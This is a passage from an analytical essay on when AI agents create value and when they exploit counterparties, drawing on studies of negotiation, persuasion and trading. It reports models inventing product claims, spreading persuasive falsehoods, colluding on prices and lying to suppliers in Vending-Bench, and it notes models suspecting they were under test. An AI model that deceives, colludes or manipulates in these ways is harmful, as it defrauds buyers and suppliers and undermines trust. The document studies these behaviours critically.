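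Practising against stored earlier versions of the agent is another way to vary the partners. Piche and colleagues found that this helped when combined with their reciprocity training, Advantage Alignment. In the game of dividing hats, books and balls, the average score fell from 111 to 83 without the stored versions. But agents trained only on their own profit became greedy even when they practised against stored versions. A competent partner can discourage greed only if it can refuse a deal, and in this game it cannot, because the rules divide every item whatever the players claim.

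### Learning to deliberate

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained Qwen3-14B to settle disagreements through discussion. They used another model to help write 1,100 dilemmas and prepared 25 pairs of opposing positions, such as minimising cost and maximising quality. For each dilemma, the model takes one position and a frozen copy takes the other, and they have seven turns to agree on a plan. GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have agreed and scores the final answer from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If the two don't agree, the score is 0.

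During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then judged how well each model resolved the conflict in 100 new dilemmas. It preferred the trained model to the original in 63% of the comparisons where it gave a consistent verdict. In 73% of comparisons, it preferred the trained model to one that had learned the same standard without discussion. With random sampling turned off, the trained model's win rate against the original fell to 57% and varied widely between runs.

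This study tests whether agents can agree on an answer, not whether they can bargain over conflicting interests. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime that someone else is in prison for. One agent argues for confidentiality and the other for justice, and the trained model proposes guiding the client to confess voluntarily. Neither agent has a payoff in this scenario that depends on the plan, or a fallback if they fail to agree. An agent that abandoned its position immediately would still earn the full reward if the resulting plan scored well.

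Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise. Because failure always scores 0, the model also never learns when to refuse a deal. This kind of training might help two agents think of early delivery, but no agent in the study could profit from a counterparty's mistakes.

### Reputation and instructions

If customers can punish a dishonest seller later, honesty may become the more profitable choice. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this in a simulated marketplace where language models write product listings and compete for sales. The platform can't check whether a claim is true. It sees only the complaint rate D, which includes some mistaken complaints. Each round, it reduces a merchant's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

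c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 0.075, excuses the complaints that even an honest merchant receives. With λ at about 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a fully trusted merchant 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation. The reason is that buyers check trusted merchants less carefully and so report fewer of their lies. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

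Losing reputation and sales barely changed how often the merchants invented product features unless the researchers also added a short note after each drop, prompting the merchant to reconsider what might have caused it. When the note stayed in memory, the fraction of added claims that were false fell by about 0.6 for two open models and by 0.17 and 0.34 for two closed ones. These merchants were prompted models from 2024 and 2025 that did not learn between rounds. An agent trained on its long-run sales might respond to the penalty without the note.

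The researchers also told merchants to exploit the threshold by lying as much as they could without being penalised. The merchants misjudged it, made up between 47% and 77% of their added claims, and lost their reputations. Yang and colleagues calculate that a liar who judged the threshold perfectly would do better, but would cause little harm unless complaints became very unreliable.

Complaints work best against lies that customers eventually discover, such as the claim that a leaky bag is waterproof. They do little for a buyer who pays 95 for the machine and never notices the mistake.

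Instructions alone had little effect on honesty. Yang and colleagues tried six ways of asking merchants to be honest, and between 43% and 93% of added claims were still false when the merchants were also under pressure to win. The only wording that helped much was a warning about the reputation penalty, and it worked only on the two closed models. When Abdulhai and colleagues told models to be truthful, a Gemma model misled its listener less than usual, but a large Llama model did not. Instructions may be better at helping agents find trades, as PieArena's scaffold did for several models.

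### A test with weak and competent counterparties

An evaluator could test whether any of these methods works by prompting a model that played no part in training to act as two different buyers. The competent buyer's instructions correctly give the machine's value as 100. The weak buyer's instructions describe the same machine but lead it to expect a value of 130. Everything else is identical, and only the seller knows that early delivery is possible. The seller negotiates with both buyers before and after training. The table shows an untrained seller and four possible results of training.

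| What the seller does | Gain from competent buyer | Gain from weak buyer | Competent buyer's gain | Weak buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained: standard delivery at 80 to both | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Standard delivery at 85 to both | 25 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Standard delivery at 80, or 95 to the weak buyer | 20 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Early delivery at 95 to both | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Early delivery at 95, or 110 to the weak buyer | 30 | 45 | 30 | 15 |

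The seller in the last row has the highest average profit, 37.5, and all its deals reach the maximum joint surplus of 60. It would score highest on either measure, but it takes 15 from the weak buyer because of that buyer's mistake. The seller that charges everyone 85 takes more from both buyers without exploiting the weak one. Only the seller that offers both buyers early delivery at 95 has learned to create value without exploiting anyone. An evaluator can recognise this seller because training raises the joint surplus with both buyers, leaves neither worse off, and creates no gap between them.

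Changing the value in the instructions tests only one weakness. Other versions of the weak buyer could forget to check their spending limit, believe any claim about rival bidders, or overlook a useful term in the contract. The developer should not know in advance which weaknesses the evaluator will use, since training could then stop the agent from exploiting those few but not others. Testing the agent against another counterparty, trained to maximize its own profit, would show whether the agent gives away its principal's share, as agents trained on joint surplus did.

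The test should also use counterparties from at least two model families. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* measures how far each contract is from the nearest efficient one and from the Nash solution. Reporting both distances would show whether an agent chose poor terms or divided the gains unevenly.

The test also needs many negotiations. The change in the gap between the two buyers depends on four averages, so estimating it as precisely as a single average takes about four times as many negotiations in each condition, if the results are independent. Using the same scenarios in every condition reduces noise, but related scenarios do not count as independent evidence. Tabacof and Joglekar ran 1,152 negotiations for each seller but treated them as only 64 independent groups in their statistical analysis.

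## Persuasion that informs and persuasion that exploits

When an agent changes somebody's mind, there may be no price or payoff to compare. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. This distinction is about method, but the outcome for the listener also matters.

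Persuasion creates value when the listener ends up with truer beliefs, or with a choice they would endorse on reflection. It exploits the listener when it relies on false claims, a concealed aim or a known bias, and leaves them worse off than a competent listener would be. A competent listener makes ordinary checks, knows whom the speaker works for, and can remain unconvinced.

Suppose the machine is worth 100 to a buyer, as before, and the seller's agent talks to the buyer before they discuss a price.

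| What the seller's agent does | Buyer's estimate before | Buyer's estimate after | Shift in the seller's favour | Buyer's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out a real feature the buyer had missed | 80 | 100 | +20 | Falls from 20 to 0 |
| Invents a feature | 80 | 130 | +50 | Rises from 20 to 30 |
| Corrects a misread specification | 130 | 100 | −30 | Falls from 30 to 0 |

Most persuasion studies measure the shift. By that measure the invented feature is the best result, and the honest correction is a failure.

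Many questions, such as whether to raise a tax, have no agreed answer, so an evaluator can't measure error. The evaluator can instead test whether listeners keep their new view after they learn how the agent persuaded them and hear the other side. This test is imperfect because people sometimes disown a sound decision when they learn that somebody influenced it.

### Hard cases

A speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose half of all machines of one type are good. A good machine passes any given test 80% of the time and a bad one 40%. One machine has passed six tests out of ten, and the seller's agent truthfully describes three of the passes. A buyer who thinks those were the only tests will estimate an 89% chance that the machine is good. A buyer who knows that there were ten tests, and that the agent chose which to mention, will estimate 55%, since most bad machines would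 also pass at least three of ten tests. A buyer who sees all ten results will estimate 44%.

The gap between 89% and 55% arises because the trusting buyer does not consider how the seller chose its evidence. A true but one-sided case therefore exploits a listener who mistakes it for a balanced one. A lawyer in court does not depend on that mistake, because everyone knows the lawyer is arguing for one side, and the opposing lawyer will describe any failed tests left out.

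An emotional appeal for a good cause is harder to classify. A description of one hungry child may make a listener act on something they already knew and cared about, and they may later be glad they gave. But the appeal may also work only because people respond more to one named child than to a thousand unnamed ones. The child benefits in both cases, but that doesn't show whether the donor would endorse the gift on reflection.

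In a fundraising experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the model to explain what a donation achieves, but people also rated it higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and could no longer detect either effect. This could mean that donors regretted their first gift or that they had forgotten the conversation.

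Covert personalisation hides from people how they are being persuaded. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone without saying so. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. While the sensing was secret, people rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the non-adaptive one on a seven-point scale. The gap fell to 0.33 after they were told, though the conversations after disclosure always came last, which may also have narrowed it.

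The sample is small, and the ordinary chatbot lacked both the heartbeat data and the instruction to adapt, so the instruction may have mattered more than the data. Larger studies have found little benefit from tailoring political arguments to individuals. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that targeted messages do much better than one generic message.

A persuader can adapt to a listener without exploiting them. A doctor who slows down because a patient looks frightened is also responding to signals the patient did not choose to send. Slowing down helps the patient understand, and the patient would probably approve of it. But a sales agent that waits for signs of fatigue before asking for a decision depends on the buyer not noticing the tactic.

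### Many claims, true or false

The fundraising experiment was the last of four, which together covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the other three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares each group's effect with that of a neutral conversation.

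| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over this group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, but still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed, which cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

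Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had made things up, and false claims contributed as much as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned something. A competent listener who could check each claim would have discounted the false ones, so some of the AI's effect probably depended on claims that listeners could not verify. Giving half the listeners a fact-checker during the conversation would show how much.

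The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the bare instruction, and personalisation added less than half a point on average.

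The researchers also trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Like an own-profit reward, this method counts only the speaker's success. Among open models, it added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the proportion of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Other changes reduced accuracy more. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its proportion of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. When the newer version was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

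The false claims do not seem to have caused the gains in persuasiveness. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. That test is weak, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, though, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. A speaker under pressure to make many claims seems to run short of true ones, and a reward for changing minds does not discourage it from adding false ones.

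Listeners may therefore come away with more accurate information and more false information. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, it made between five and six, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced about 15 accurate claims and between six and seven false ones per conversation, compared with about five accurate claims and one false one in the average condition.

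### Does persuasion need a hidden aim?

Open persuasion can be far more effective than covert persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

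The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its user to raise the subject, whereas the open conversation was entirely about it. The result mainly shows that a chatbot in everyday use gets few chances to persuade. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world.

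Two other experiments tested secrecy more directly and got different results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling participants that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and neither did replacing its instruction to persuade with permission to present relevant facts. The effect shrank substantially only when the chatbot had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which covered 60 British policy issues, some participants saw a card before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's aim and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on every issue, by at least 2 points, while a simple label had little effect.

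The example of the ten tests suggests why disclosure might matter for arguments about policy but not for arguments about conspiracy theories. Most popular conspiracy theories are false, so a fair summary of the evidence would support the same conclusion as the chatbot's arguments. A policy usually has good arguments on both sides, so a listener who learns that the chatbot will present only one side has reason to discount what it says. But the disclosures also differed, since the card revealed the chatbot's instructions in full.

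On the policy issues, then, part of the effect depended on listeners not knowing what the chatbot was trying to do. In two studies with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that developers can prompt chatbots to persuade and to give selective information. People who resist more after such a warning are not necessarily judging better, because they could be rejecting sound arguments along with bad ones. To find out, researchers would have to give the warning before both accurate and inaccurate arguments and compare how much it reduces persuasion in each case.

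### Training on the audience's choice

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini commented on both and chose one. The model then learned to imitate the version the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

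Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the source material. The table shows the results of text feedback. Its second column shows how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Task and model | Win rate above 50% (points) | Type of message counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
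| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Contains disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Contains disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Contains disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Contains disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. When pitching a watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material, but the model trained with text feedback called it "soft and flexible silicone", a claim that appears nowhere in the product description. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

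The best-known figures from the study are relative increases, which make small changes look large. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose by 189%, but only from 1.7% to 4.8%. The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

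In absolute terms, Llama's sales win rate rose by 5.9 points while misrepresentation rose by 0.3, which suggests that lying explains only a small part of the gain. The rest must have come from clearer writing, better selection of true features, or exaggeration too vague for the checker to flag, such as "high-quality materials". As with the bargaining agents trained for profit, nothing in the reward discouraged deception.

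### Rewarding accuracy and testing what lasts

If false claims add little persuasive force, a developer should be able to remove many of them without making an honest agent much less persuasive. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory to people who were unsure about it. The study used a version without safeguards, the standard version, and the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

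| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | Clearly false claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and had no detectable effect on arguing against one. This is what a safeguard should do, since a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Some of the remaining 4.6 points may come from false claims that got through, and some from true claims that were misleading together.

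In training, a developer could have the chatbot choose its most persuasive draft that passes a fact-check, or reduce its reward for each false claim. Neither would stop the seller who mentions only three passed tests. When the developer knows the answer, a better reward is the reduction in the listener's error, which Abdulhai and colleagues' deception score also tracks. In the ten-test example, the buyer starts at 50% and the full record implies 44%, so describing all ten tests earns 6 points. Describing only three passes moves a trusting buyer to 89%, which raises the error from 6 to 45 points and so loses 39. To earn this reward, a persuader would have to tell buyers about the failed tests.

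For questions without a known answer, an evaluator can ask listeners again after they have heard the other side. Suppose an agent moves a listener from 50 to 70, and the best opposing case brings them back to 65. The evaluator could then reward the agent for only the 15 points that survived. Costello and colleagues did something similar for ethical reasons. After the version without safeguards argued for a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation, so none of the original shift survived.

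The people who heard the case against a theory did not then hear an equally strong reply, so the result may partly reflect the advantage of speaking last. A fair test would vary the order of the arguments and use equally capable speakers on both sides. It should also include a follow-up with listeners after some months, because most of the AI's effect on policy opinions disappeared in that time even though nobody argued back.

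Another option is to train against a listener that allows for the speaker's motives. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* uses reinforcement learning to make small models more persuasive, and draws on Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which the listener knows how the speaker selects information and discounts it accordingly. After hearing of three passed tests, such a listener would move to 55% instead of 89%, so the seller would gain much less by hiding the failures.

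### When the listener is an agent

Sellers' agents will increasingly make their case to buyers' agents. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies by the software company Salesforce, including the car negotiation in which sellers who knew the buyer's priorities did worse. The paper opens with a person who asks an assistant for a reliable sedan under $35,000. The assistant talks to three dealers' agents and recommends a Tesla Model 3. The dealers' agents make their case to the assistant, but the person it represents would bear the consequences of any mistake.

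Another of the studies used *MMPersuade*, a benchmark by Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) for models that process both images and text, to test how product images affect such choices. In 450 scenarios, a persuader tried to move six models away from their original choice, for example from a BMW to a Tesla, using text alone, text with a description of an image, or the image itself. Images made sales persuasion about 17% more effective than text alone. When the persuader spread misinformation, describing a misleading image made the models more cautious, but showing it made them easier to sway. If the words and the image carry the same false message, a competent listener would reject both, so the image's extra effect is exploitation. In the sales scenarios, though, a photograph may give the buyer useful information, and the number of switches alone doesn't show whether the new choice suited the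 buyer better.

The remaining study, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), ran 4,400 simulations in which between 18 and 42 agents read and reposted messages about a policy for ten rounds. After each round, it measured each agent's belief from the probabilities the agent gave to seven possible answers. With one persuader in the most-followed position, between 69% and 83% of agents moved noticeably towards its view in the sparser networks, but only 22% to 52% did in the densest one. These results are more mixed than the summary in *When Agents Meet*, which reports that a single persuader "shifted entire networks". Agents that had moved then passed the argument on, but agents acknowledged a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of messages, so a company that read only its agents' messages would miss almost all of these shifts.

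When a second persuader argued the opposite case, average beliefs ended close to each model's view of the policy before the simulation, so hearing both sides undid much of the effect one persuader could have alone. Venkit and colleagues describe the result as polarisation, but the 57.8% of GPT-4o agents they cite began near neutral and then wavered. Since these policy questions had no agreed answers, it is unclear whether hearing both sides improved the agents' beliefs.

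Making a buyer's agent harder to persuade is not enough to protect its principal. Suppose an agent chooses between two options, its first choice is right 70% of the time, and a seller always argues for the other option. An agent that never gives way is right 70% of the time, and one that always gives way is right 30% of the time. An agent that can tell good arguments from bad ones could do better than either. If a test contained only misleading pitches, the agent that never gives way would get a perfect score, and training on that test would teach agents to ignore good arguments too.

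A developer can instead train the agent on both true and false claims that the dealer's car is cheaper and more reliable than the one the agent had picked, and reward it for the final choice. The true and false pitches should be equally confident and long, so that the agent has to check the claims against the specifications and its principal's request. An assistant trained this way would reject the Model 3 if it didn't meet the principal's needs, but would still accept a better sedan from the next dealer.

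## Trading agents and gains made at the expense of outsiders

Two agents can understand each other perfectly, deal honestly and both benefit, while outsiders lose more than the agents gain. Value creation, as defined here, excludes such deals because outsiders bear the losses. This exclusion matters most in markets, where sellers can deal with each other as well as with customers, and a trader's profit often comes from people it never meets.

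### Two sellers agree on a price

Suppose two sellers can each supply the machine at a cost of 60, and eight buyers want one each. The buyers value it at 100, 95, 90, 85, 80, 75, 70 and 65. Competition has pushed the price down to 65, so all eight buy, four from each seller. The sellers' agents then agree to charge 85, and only the first four buyers still buy.

| | Price of 65 | Price of 85 | Change |
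|---|---|---|---|
| Machines sold | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Each seller's profit | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Buyers' total gain | 140 | 30 | −110 |
| Total for everyone | 180 | 130 | −50 |

Counting only the two sellers, the agreement creates 60. The four remaining buyers each pay the sellers 20 more, 80 in total. The other four buyers go without a machine and lose 30 between them, and the sellers lose 20 of profit on those sales, for a combined loss of 50 that goes to no one.

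As with the hiker in the desert, this isn't exploitation under the definition used here, because the buyers make no mistake.

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. If one keeps its price at 85 and the other cuts to 80, the cheaper seller makes five sales and earns 100, and its rival earns nothing. The generous strategies that sustain cooperation between two firms would also keep the price at 85. An agent that learns to cooperate with other agents may therefore serve the public worse than one that undercuts them.

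### Where trading profits come from

A trader can earn the same profit in ways that affect other people very differently. One way is to supply liquidity, which means being ready to trade when others want to. For example, a pension fund may want to sell shares an hour before a buyer arrives. A dealer can buy the shares at 99.95 and sell them to that buyer at 100.05. The 0.10 difference pays the dealer for waiting and for the risk that the price falls before the sale, and both investors get to trade when they want.

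A trader can also bring information into prices. A trader who studies a company and concludes that its shares, now at 100, are worth 110 will buy until the price rises. The people who sold too cheaply lose what the trader gains, so any value comes later, when the more accurate price guides investment. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that the profit can be far larger than this value. For example, a trader who learns of a result one minute before its announcement may earn as much as one who discovers something that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

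Speed is a third source. When the price of a futures contract on American shares jumps in Chicago, dealers' offers in New York to trade a fund that holds the same shares are out of date for a few thousandths of a second. The dealers rush to cancel those offers while other firms rush to trade at the old price.

Traders can also profit by misleading others. In spoofing, a trader who wants to sell places large buy orders, intending to cancel them. Other traders mistake these orders for real demand and bid up the price, and the spoofer sells to them. The buyers' losses fit the definition of exploitation, and other honest traders also lose because everybody learns to trust visible orders less.

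### A race that investors pay for

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, showed why competition doesn't remove the profit from stale quotes. In a simplified version of their model, investors trade with a dealer λ times an hour, each paying h, which is half the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices. News moves the price μ times an hour by an amount J, which is larger than h. N equally fast firms choose between being the dealer and trying to trade on the dealer's stale quotes. After each piece of news, the dealer cancels in time with probability 1/N. Their hourly profits are

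dealer: λh − μ(J − h)(N − 1)/N

each other firm: μ(J − h)/N

Firms switch roles until both are equally profitable, which happens when λh = μ(J − h). With 100 investor trades and ten 10-cent price jumps an hour, h is about 0.91 cents, so investors pay about 91 cents an hour in total. This amount doesn't depend on how many firms there are or how fast they are. If every firm buys a faster connection, investors pay the same as before, and the firms spend their winnings on cables and antennas.

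Budish and colleagues' data fit this account. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a price gap between the Chicago futures contract and the New York fund fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races using 2015 records from the London Stock Exchange. Unlike ordinary market data, which show only the winner, the records included failed attempts to trade or cancel. Each large British share had about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth half the smallest possible price step. Averaged over all trading, race profits were about 50 pence for every £10,000 traded, which would be roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock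 markets. Removing the races would lower investors' cost of liquidity by an estimated 17%, although this figure relies on a model in which competition passes the saving on to investors.

The main counterargument is that fast traders supply much of the market's liquidity. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) found that automated trading on the New York Stock Exchange narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares. A dealer that can cancel quickly can offer better prices, and somebody has to bring New York's prices into line with Chicago's. These points support automated trading, but they don't show that the last few microseconds are worth paying for. Hardly any investment decision depends on a price being right five microseconds sooner. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and execute them together at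 one price. Firms would still correct prices quickly, but they would compete mostly on price.

Language-model agents can also lead businesses to compete on speed. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market where customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and pay for orders. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also tended to take the first proposal it received. This made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality, so businesses would do better to invest in quick replies than in better products. A customer's agent could remove much of this advantage by waiting for several offers before comparing them, much as an exchange would by collecting orders.

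### Collusion without instructions

Language models can reach high prices on their own. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The instructions told the agents to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, but they soon charged more than competing sellers would. Harmless-looking changes in the wording affected how far prices rose, and the researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war.

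Agents that can talk to each other may also make explicit agreements. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, sellers had an optional chat channel, and models from every major developer repeatedly used it to form cartels. One agent proposed that all the sellers ask for 63 in the next round. The prompts told each agent to maximise its total profit and described it as a pure execution algorithm, which may have discouraged it from considering anything else.

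Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar experiment with three to eight sellers who all paid a wholesale price of 10. Sellers with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Sellers without one matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but sellers of identical goods who compete fiercely will also end up with identical prices, just above 10. A price that stays well above 10 is better evidence of collusion.

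Consumers can lose even if the firms that profit are not competitors and never communicate. A review in *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies for profiting from biases in customers' shopping agents. For example, a platform might learn to put a product at the top of the list while its seller learns which phrases the shopping agent overrates, leaving no agreement in their messages for an investigator to find.

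### Running a vending machine for profit

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, has published the most detailed evidence on how agents treat everyone around them when only profit counts. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts. In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can trade and make agreements, but each is scored separately.

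In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 played against each other. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Sol deceived its rivals, but its customers paid a cent less than they would have if it had kept its word. Opus 5 broke the most agreements, 11 compared with Sol's two and Kimi K3's one, according to TechFeed. It also offered competitors bulk discounts on condition that they followed its retail prices. A count of broken promises treats every breach as a fault, although customers benefit when sellers break a promise to overcharge them.

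Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found that none of the three models colluded, but all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5, for example, was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, the price it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

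| Model | Average final balance when playing alone | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

The most profitable model in the table is the honest one, so a high score did not require lying. Honesty could still reduce profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deception, but also earned less. Neither comparison isolates the effect of lying on profit, because the models differ in many other ways. A better test would run one model with and without a filter that blocks false statements to suppliers.

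Newer models have not always behaved better than older ones. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, which followed its post on Opus 4.8, reports that Fable 5 lied about having a cheaper quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. Fable 5 was the only one of three models in the arena to start price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

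These models may also have known that they were in a simulation. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper describing the benchmark, including how it calculates demand, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It also ordered too little to get wholesale prices, haggled weakly and finished twelfth. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in a real business, or lie more freely because it thinks nobody will get hurt, so its conduct in the simulation is an uncertain guide to how it would behave in a real business.

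### A shopkeeper that gave too much away

An agent can also fail because its customers take advantage of it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a Claude model called Claudius in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for far less than they cost.

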